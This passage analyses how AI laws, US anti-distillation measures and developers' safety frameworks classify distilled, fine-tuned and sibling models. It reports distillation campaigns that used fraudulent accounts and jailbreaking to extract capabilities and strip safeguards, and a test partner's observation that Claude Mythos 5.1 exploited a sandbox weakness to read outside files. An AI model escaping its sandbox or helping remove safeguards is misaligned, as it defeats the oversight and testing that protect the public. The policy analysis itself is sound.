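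A lower threshold for distilled models might cover one case that New York's teacher-based clause could not have. A developer may start from a teacher below the usual threshold and use distillation to reach the ability of a model above it, without ever training a model that large.

### The 15% rule for fine-tuning

A developer can also stay below a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, if the law doesn't count the compute used for fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They had in mind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked.

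The figure comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs. Pistillo and Villalobos take the random variation in a model's test error to be about 1%, so an improvement has to be about 2% before one can be 95% confident that it is real. They assume that the error falls with compute raised to the power of 0.15:

required compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

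That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. The partner's fine-tune P, at 2.2% of C's compute, would not count. The version the partner trained with another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would count, because that is 16.7% of C's compute and brings its total to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, over the American threshold. The 15% limit is less than half the European Commission's limit of one third. Pistillo and Villalobos expect it to affect only large organisations, since 15% of a run at the threshold would cost about $15 million.

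The calculation is more precise than its assumptions allow. The Chinchilla law includes a constant error that no training can remove, and the power of 0.15 applies only to the remaining error. If the constant were half of the total, the remaining error would have to fall by 4% to reduce the total by 2%, which takes 31% more compute rather than 14.4%. The law also describes models trained from scratch, with size and data growing together, whereas fine-tuning normally leaves the size unchanged.

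For dangerous skills, however, 15% may be far too high. Average error can change only slightly while performance in one subject changes a lot. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention UL2R, a training method that can greatly improve performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. Their rule is meant to separate ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, and it may do that reasonably well, but a fine-tune below 15% could still be unsafe.

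### The replacement text

In December 2025, Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported that Hochul had proposed replacing the whole bill with language from California's SB 53, without the provisions on distillation. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources complained. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also described the proposal as a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to amend it.

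Law firms then published conflicting summaries. *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a Jones Walker article in the National Law Review dated 2 January, describes the distillation provision as part of the final framework. Alston & Bird's summary also lists models distilled at a cost of more than $5 million. But Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), published a week after Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, gives a definition that does not include distilled models.

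Wiley is right. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026; A9449 in the Assembly), repeals the entire original article in section 2 and inserts a new one. The new article has no clause on distilled models and no definition of knowledge distillation. Jones Walker wrote before legislators introduced the amendment and seems to have combined the signed text with the changes announced by then.

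The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law. The amendment that postponed it came eight days after that due date, so on a literal reading the distillation clause was in force for those eight days.

In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), Hochul objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This general objection doesn't explain why the amendments removed distilled models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning New York with California. That probably explains the removal, since California's SB 53 has no distillation clause.

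### Distilled models from January 2027

Under the new text, a distilled model is a frontier model only if it passes the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP. S used less than a hundredth of that, or about a fifteenth if the compute for the generated tokens counts. A student that starts from a slimmed-down copy of M's weights probably does pass, at 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP, and so needs a transparency report, because New York now uses California's formula, which includes the original training of a "preceding foundation model".

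Even if M is kept in-house, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law defines catastrophic risk through incidents that involve a frontier model. If someone used S to build a weapon, the incident would not count unless a frontier model was also involved, even though M had generated part of S's training data. The amendment also dropped the requirement to test whether a model could be modified or used to create another frontier model.

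A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It might be able to ask frontier developers to report the student models they train, but it probably could not make S a frontier model, because the statute sets that definition. The office can recommend changes to the law in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. If Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act by then, the act's bar on new state obligations could stop New York from restoring the clause.

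## Distillation by outsiders without permission, and the American response in 2026

New York's clause would have regulated some distilled models in their own right. The federal response in 2026 to students like O, whose developers have no tie to the teacher's developer, dealt mostly with how those developers obtained the teacher's outputs. American companies complained of copying on a huge scale, and the White House and Congress looked for ways to punish it.

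### The accusations

OpenAI told a House committee in a February letter that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a post from 23 February. It accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

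| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic later accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). That averages about 27 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach. The pattern is visible only across accounts, when thousands of similar requests concentrate on a few valuable skills. Anthropic linked the first three campaigns to particular companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on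 their own services. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The government then made its own accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to build K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. Johnson notes that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. The agencies said that the six had obtained billions of tokens from American models in campaigns going back to at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably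 aware of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and in July Moonshot did not answer Johnson's questions before publication. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The American agencies also call the technique legitimate, but they object to the false accounts, the disguised traffic and the evasion of the providers' controls.

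Outsiders can confirm very little of this. Anthropic published totals and descriptions rather than its logs. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), a legal analysis from the spring, points out that the debate had until then relied on disclosures by the targeted companies. The September advisory adds the government's assertion and a list of the models that each named company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Even complete logs would show only what a company collected, and looking for traces of a teacher model in a finished student model requires separate technical tests.

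### Toner on what distillation contributes

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, gave the Senate a more cautious account on 22 April. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that large AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models. Academics also distil other companies' models, which the field largely accepts as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. The campaigns that American companies reported differed because they were meant to train competing models, which broke the providers' terms of service. By that standard S is ordinary distillation, and O may or may not be, depending on M's terms and the outsider's plans.

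Toner also told the senators that nobody can steal a whole model by distilling it. Unlike a thief who copies M's weights, an outsider who collects M's outputs has only some training data, and still needs chips, engineers and the rest of a training pipeline. She thought it was unclear how much distillation had helped Chinese developers, and unlikely that it was the main reason they kept up with American ones.

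Applied to O, the numbers are small. Suppose that the outsider holds as many exchanges with M as Alibaba allegedly held with Claude, and that each yields 2,000 tokens (the true average is not public):

tokens collected: 2.88 × 10^7 × 2,000 ≈ 5.8 × 10^10

compute to generate them: 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (5.8 × 10^10) ≈ 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 6% of the trillion tokens that S's developer kept, and the compute is about a third of 1% of the European threshold. M's outputs are therefore very unlikely to push O over a compute threshold, but they could still greatly affect what O can do if the outsider uses them in post-training.

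The other evidence is mixed. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think-tank memo that favours government action, acknowledges that a teacher's outputs do not always improve a student and may not help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's account suggests they can help with reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek allegedly had Claude grade answers for it. The September advisory describes distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. This came from one anonymous source, but it is some of the better evidence that distillation speeds up development. The same week, though, Z.AI released a different model,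 built on one it already had.

Toner recommended measures that would help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and clarifying antitrust law so that companies can coordinate their defences. She warned against policies aimed only at distillation, which could draw resources away from problems like AI-assisted cyberattacks. She also argued that companies should not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold safety test results. This may be her most useful point for O, because a regulator would learn from the August results on M what to look for in M's students.

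### The White House memorandum

The day after Toner testified, Kratsios issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It concerns "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) to extract capabilities from American models. It names no companies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments by the government:

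1. Share information with American AI companies about the campaigns and who runs them.
2. Help the companies coordinate against the campaigns.
3. Develop best practices with industry for detecting and countering them.
4. Explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

Kratsios makes a safety argument as well as an economic one. He says the campaigns let foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). Anthropic had similarly argued in February that models built this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, although it gave no test results for the accused companies' models. None of the four commitments deals with the missing safeguards.

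### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security wrote that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. H.R. 8283 was not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it to gain time to develop American models safely. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

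The details below come from the version introduced in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The extraction must also involve at least one of the following:

- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
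- using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms of service that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to train another model

Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. Training is exempt if it complies with the terms or the owner has authorised it.

The teacher must be American-owned, and its owner must not have willingly shared its weights. M qualifies if its developer offers it only through an API. If the developer released S for download, anyone could train on S's outputs without committing an extraction attack, even though S learned from M.

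The penalties apply only to "entities of concern". These include foreign companies based in China, Russia or another country that the Secretary of State designates, and companies under their control. They also include any other foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, so a Canadian start-up could become one just by distilling M against its terms.

| Measure | Attacks covered | Compulsory? |
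|---|---|---|
| Public list of attackers, kept by the State Department | Those in the past year | Yes |
| Vote on adding the attacker to the Entity List | Those after the government's first assessment | The vote is, but the listing is not |
| Freezing property and transactions under American control | Any the government has identified, including earlier ones | No |

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology, which can include AI chips. The first assessment is due within 180 days of enactment and the vote within 210. On a literal reading, the first vote might therefore cover only about a month of attacks. If the outsider had collected M's outputs in May 2026 and the bill became law in January 2027, then by the time the assessment was finished the collection could be too old for both the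 public list and the vote. The President could still freeze the outsider's property.

Just Security defends the government's discretion over sanctions as a source of bargaining power. The government can offer to hold back if a company gives up its false accounts and makes verifiable commitments. The risk is that it holds back for other reasons. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

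### No safety duty on the student

Neither NSTM-4 nor the introduced bill sets safety requirements for a student model or its developer, so O's developer would not have to test O, add safeguards, report incidents or withdraw it. The bill calls for the government to assess the national-security consequences of successful attacks, which could lead officials to examine students like O, but it doesn't require them to test any. The public list names people and organisations rather than models, so a company using O could not use it to find out whether O had learned anything dangerous from M.

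A newer House proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, takes a similar approach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). These standards would help M's developer protect M, but would not address O once it exists.

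There is a reasonable case for concentrating on deterrence. American regulators would struggle to make a company in Beijing test its models, but the threat of losing access to American chips might persuade it not to distil M at all. However, deterrence can't make an existing student safer. Among the federal texts, only the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would apply to the student models themselves, and only to those made after an order against the teacher.

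### The dispute over the definition

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Maldonado (2026) calls the bill a strong starting point but wants targeted changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) is a Taiwanese news report that seems to summarise the Center's criticism without naming it. It reports that critics think the bill's definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. They want the definition to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the list, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

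The bill's wording supports the objection. Breaking the terms of service is enough to make distillation a model extraction attack, whatever its scale and whether or not the student model will compete with its teacher. A doctoral student in Toronto who trained a small model on a few thousand of M's answers, under her own name but against M's terms, would have carried out such an attack, though Toner would probably regard her project as ordinary research.

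FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, disagrees, saying that the bill protects legitimate research by separating distillation that the model's owner has approved from illicit extraction. This is true of approved research, but the critics are worried about researchers who never asked for approval. A better defence is that the government is unlikely to freeze a doctoral student's property. But the government must publicly list the attackers it identifies, and being listed could end a research career.

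The critics' version of the bill also has a drawback, because it would not cover a foreign company that bought millions of answers under its own name, in breach of M's terms. M's developer could close the account and sue, but the company would keep the answers.

### How O's treatment depends on its developer

Under the introduced bill, the same student could have very different consequences for its developer:

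| How the developer obtains M's outputs | Extraction attack? | Penalties possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, through false accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian company, under its own name but against M's terms | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian company, with permission | No | No |
| American company, through false accounts | Yes | No, because the penalties are only for foreign persons |
| Any company, from a public collection of M's answers | Probably not, because it never queried M | Probably not |

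American policy is not directed against the outsider, O, if it buys M's outputs lawfully. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes distillation under a permissive licence as authorised. Yet a student trained on lawfully bought answers has the same abilities as one trained on the same answers obtained by fraud, and no better safeguards unless the contract requires them. A lawful sale is the easiest case in which to give O a safety duty, because M's developer could write testing and reporting requirements into the contract, as Orrick suggests for fine-tunes. Many Chinese companies cannot lawfully buy Claude's outputs this way, because Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

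Publishing O's weights makes any penalty on its developer less useful, because sanctions cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. This holds even if there is "nothing open about supposedly open models" that come from malicious exploitation, as Kratsios writes in NSTM-4, according to MeriTalk. Sanctions could also hurt American companies with no part in the distillation. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use its openly released models. It also cites research suggesting that other Chinese developers pick up extracted capabilities from such releases, which would make sanctions on individual companies less effective.

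If O's developer is outside the United States, the bill can put pressure on it only through its need for American chips, customers or banks. The EU's rules apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based and however it obtained its training data. If O is a general-purpose model, a Chinese developer selling it in Europe would have a provider's ordinary duties, and the safety duties too if O is in the systemic-risk class. An American developer that distilled M through false accounts and sold O only at home would face no penalties under H.R. 8283 and, because O is below 10^26 FLOP, no frontier-model duties in California or New York. M's developer could sue it for breach of contract, but nobody would have to find out whether O had the capability M showed in the August tests.

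## How AI developers classify sibling models under their own safety frameworks

A developer's own safety framework may require it to test models related to M even where no law does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish such a framework. They release new model versions several times a year, so they need a rule for deciding which ones to test fully and which to classify by comparison with a model they have already tested.

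Developers' rules for classifying sibling models can have legal effect, since SB 53 relies on large developers' own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report. Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate compliance documents for SB 53 and the EU's rules, but their main frameworks are older and voluntary.

### Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by criminals and other non-state attackers. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

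Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied this rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out.

Other Claude models of that year received different levels:

| Model | Release | Safeguards |
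|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (smaller) | May 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smaller still) | October 2025 | ASL-2 |

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 after Opus 4 but put it at a lower level, ASL-2, because its tests indicated only limited weapons risks. The level did not depend on the product line either, since Sonnet moved up a level within four months. A shared brand name does not establish that one model was trained from another or on its outputs. These decisions therefore show how a company treats a weaker model in its range, which may or may not be a descendant of the stronger one.

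The policy also specified when a model needed a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic first checked whether it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. That meant either of two things:

- a gain on automated tests in risky subjects equal to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement
- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other enhancements, which Anthropic measured by the calendar because it had no better way to estimate their effect

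Below both limits, no further testing was necessary, although the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

Suppose M's developer had the same rule and had fully assessed C in February. M used just 1.2 times as much compute as C, so it would need a comprehensive assessment only if post-training raised its test scores far more than expected from the compute, or once six months had passed. The developer could release M in May, relying on C's assessment.

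Anthropic's policy also covered saved copies, allowing the company to "deploy or store" a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The policy did not require Anthropic to test each checkpoint. But if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, Anthropic would compare any model still in pretraining with that model, and pause training if the new model became equally capable.

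### A comparison without a number

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) now describe only the safeguards on existing models, because the company found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future ones. Under the July 2026 version, every three to six months the company publishes a risk report that covers all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of a newly released model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than all the models whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

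The new comparison has no fourfold limit or any other number, and its reference point moves more easily. Suppose a company releases three models in a row, each improving on the last by the equivalent of 1.6 times the effective compute. After the third release the total gain is:

1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 4.1

The 2025 rule compared a new model with the last fully assessed one, so the third model would need a comprehensive assessment if neither of the first two had received one. Under the 2026 rule, an analysis in a system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) is enough to make that model the new point of comparison. The company would then compare the third model with the second, and might never judge a gain of 1.6 times to be significant. The regular risk reports reduce this problem because they cover all public models, however small the gain over the previous one.

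Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's November release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of the company's second biology threshold, but asks what test result would have crossed it. Graders estimated that reproducing the test participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

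Anthropic has sometimes tied a duty to a fixed reference model instead. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) writes that it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" Claude Opus 4.5, because it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It published a report for Opus 4.6 in February. The reference model stays the same, but Anthropic still decides which models clearly exceed it.

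### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Fable is open to all customers and has extra filters for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted people and organisations. If a model is defined by its weights and architecture, these are one model in two systems, so Anthropic has no reason to test their underlying capabilities twice, though it does have to test the filters separately.

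Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as crossing the lower biology threshold, which concerns help with known weapons, because it had conservatively treated earlier, generally less capable models as crossing it. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model crosses this threshold. The inference from earlier models is sound as long as the new model is at least as strong in the relevant subject. In the card's summary, Anthropic states that the model has the capability, but in the discussion of the test results it says only that the model may have it.

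Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts in developing new weapons. It still kept the wider restrictions on biology research that it had chosen for Mythos 5, although Mythos 5.1's own classification did not require them.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Fable again has the stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Their shared weights do not make Mythos 5.2 a copy of Mythos 5.1, and the version number alone does not show how much of the earlier model's training carried over.

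### Which snapshot the testers used

A company may test one snapshot of a model and release another. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and bases its final classification on the release candidate's results and the trend across earlier snapshots.

The system card for Mythos 5.1 is inconsistent on this point. One passage states that Anthropic ran all the evaluations in the chapter on catastrophic risks on the final snapshot. A few pages later, the account of the biology tests describes several snapshots, including an earlier "helpful-only" one, which Anthropic had left without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The second account is more specific and is probably the accurate one:

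| Biology tests | Snapshot |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming and trials with human participants | Generally the earlier helpful-only one |
| Automated tests for help with known weapons | The earlier helpful-only one for several scores |
| Automated tests for developing new weapons | The final one |

A helpful-only snapshot is useful for testing because a refusal to answer a question about viruses reveals little about a model's capabilities, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. However, the snapshot lacks whatever the final model learned afterwards. Anthropic calls the earlier snapshot representative but does not report comparing the two on the same biology tests. The snapshot also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic does not think this affected its conclusions.

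For M's developer, the equivalent would be to test a copy from April and release the model in May. If the last weeks of training focused mainly on tone and refusals, the April results would probably hold. If they included reinforcement learning on scientific problems, the April copy could be noticeably weaker than M in the relevant science. A short run of the automated tests on both copies would help tell these cases apart.

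### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two main capability thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. Models rated High need safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company evaluates every frontier model it plans to release. It also evaluates incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. It evaluates an existing model again if a significant change in how customers can use it, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, means the earlier reports no longer apply. The federal FRONTIER Act includes such changes among its examples of substantial modification.

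If M's developer used this rule, S would not need a full evaluation as long as it was about as capable as the developer expected. But the developer can notice an unexpected ability only by looking for it, so it would at least have to run quick automated tests on S in every subject that matters. OpenAI gives frequent releases as a reason for having evaluations that scale.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 more cautiously than the rule requires. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI gives the two smaller models the flagship's rating in every category, treating all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement.

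OpenAI says that it is "treating" Terra and Luna as High. This may be a precaution, so it does not show that they are as dangerous as Sol. The three models share a rating, but OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capability profile, presumably after measuring something about each one. Calling the models a "family" also does not mean that OpenAI distilled Terra and Luna from Sol.

Model names are an especially poor guide to classification in this case. In GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, Astra is the flagship and Sol is the cheaper model. The Sol rated in July held a different place in the range, so the shared name is not a good reason for a regulator to carry over its rating.

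### Google DeepMind's test for later versions

Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind carries out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It assesses a later version of the model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

This works well for a series of small updates to one model, but it is harder to apply to S. If S counts as a later version of M, it needs no new assessment, because it performs worse than M overall. If S counts as a new frontier model, it needs an assessment at its first release. Here too, a shared name is not enough to decide. Google calls several models Gemini 4, but that does not show that one was distilled from another or that an assessment of the largest covers the rest.

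The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. The April 2026 revision adds lower Tracked Capability Levels in some subjects. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, a model at a tracked level goes through proportionate assessment and mitigation before it reaches a critical one. If a model reached a critical level and its smaller sibling fell somewhat short, a company with both levels could give the sibling moderate safeguards. A company with only critical levels would have to choose between the larger model's safeguards and none.

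### Internal versions

An unreleased model can be more capable than any on sale, and a company may keep dozens of versions for research. Anthropic's risk reports cover an internal model only if it could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report, either from misalignment (acting on harmful goals of its own) or from automated research. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks of this kind significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly.

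Biological weapons risk is not among the grounds for including an internal model in a risk report. If M's developer followed this policy and kept M to itself, the August result alone would not bring M into a report. This exclusion is defensible if only trusted staff can use M, but it relies heavily on nobody stealing the weights. OpenAI draws a similar line for its legal compliance. The processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal ones, but they cover internal models only for risks from getting round oversight.

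When developers group models in one report, the weaker ones can get little space. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes most of its long chapter on misalignment to an argument about Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", according to its contents list. The section on all other models starts on page 75, and the next section starts on page 76. A page may be enough if the other models are weaker in every relevant way, because the argument for the strongest models then covers them. It would not be enough for an older model that behaves worse and has slightly lower test scores.

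### Copies held by testers, partners and customers

Outside testers often receive model versions that the public never gets. Anthropic gives them iterations with harmlessness training, iterations without it, or both kinds. One partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it in the system card.

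OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. At the US government's request, it first gave the models to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government, and continued testing during the preview. OpenAI already treated all three models as High when the partners received them. For its later Astra model, OpenAI promised testing partners a set of recommended security controls and began monitoring all agentic use, including during training and evaluation.

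These measures protect a version while others are using it, but they do not determine what happens to a snapshot that someone else already has when tests of a later one raise the classification. Anthropic's current policy has no recall procedure for that case. A developer hardly needs one for a snapshot on its own servers, since it can end access. For example, when Anthropic upgraded its Project Glasswing partners from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in June 2026, it could change the version they used without collecting any files. C is different because the partner has the weights.

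The 2025 policy came closer to addressing C. For models that needed ASL-3, Anthropic had to document how the models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could block some answers, send questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model, or isolate the weights. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. The rewritten policy drops these steps, though the Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

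In 2025, Anthropic left a margin in its assessments in case someone modified a model through its fine-tuning products, or stole and modified it, in the months after testing. It acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. It also warned that a model might be unable to pass the ASL-3 misuse tests if the company released its weights or gave untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning, since either would make the safeguards easy to remove. Anthropic's current policy no longer deals explicitly with customers' fine-tuning. A risk report could still cover it, but the policy does not require this. OpenAI's approach suits the problem better, since it treats the launch of a fine-tuning service as a possible reason for a new evaluation.

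### Inheriting a classification or testing for one

Developers can carry over either a restriction or a clearance from one model to a related one. Anthropic carried over a restriction when it treated Mythos 5.1 as able to help with known weapons because it had treated weaker models that way. A company carries over a clearance when it skips tests for a version that is not much better than one it has already cleared. Carrying over a clearance by mistake can put a dangerous model on sale without safeguards, while a mistaken restriction deprives users of some useful answers. The EU's "similarly safe or safer" test also lets clearances carry over, but it sets more conditions than the companies' own rules do.

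Precautionary inheritance uses only restrictions: a relative keeps its parent's level until tests show that it is safer. It has real costs. Anthropic accepts that the filters on Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests, and they are likelier to do so than those on Claude Opus 5. The running costs also weigh more on small models. Suppose a filter with 2 billion parameters reads every token that a model handles. The filter then adds this much to the compute per token:

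for M: 2 / 300 ≈ 0.7%

for S: 2 / 8 = 25%

25% is a lot for a model whose main attraction is its price. A restriction that relies on such a filter could also stop the developer from offering S for download.

Separate testing avoids needless restrictions, as it did for Haiku 4.5, but it is slow. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a comprehensive assessment and make the resulting decision within about a month. If one team of specialists spent a month on each of M, C, P and S, it would need four months, which is longer than the three months between the end of M's training and the August results. Tests with people are hard to speed up. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists paired with experts in using language models had 16 hours to work on a single research problem, and independent specialists then graded the work.

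Tests can also miss abilities. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Small differences between siblings are especially unreliable. Mythos 5 scored higher than Opus 5 on Anthropic's updated version of a virology test (0.59 to 0.55) but lower on the older version (0.56 to 0.59). A company using this test to decide which model was safer would have got opposite answers from the two versions. Anthropic sensibly treats the differences as not meaningful, and a developer asking for lighter safeguards on S should have to show a much larger gap.

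GPT-5.6 is some evidence that precaution is commercially practical. OpenAI could sell the cheapest model in the family with the same High rating as the flagship, provided it could adapt the safeguards. The 2025 Claude models show that a company can also give a small model a lower level after testing it. Neither case shows how often small models wrongly receive a low rating, because the companies publish their decisions and test scores but have no independent measure of the true risk.

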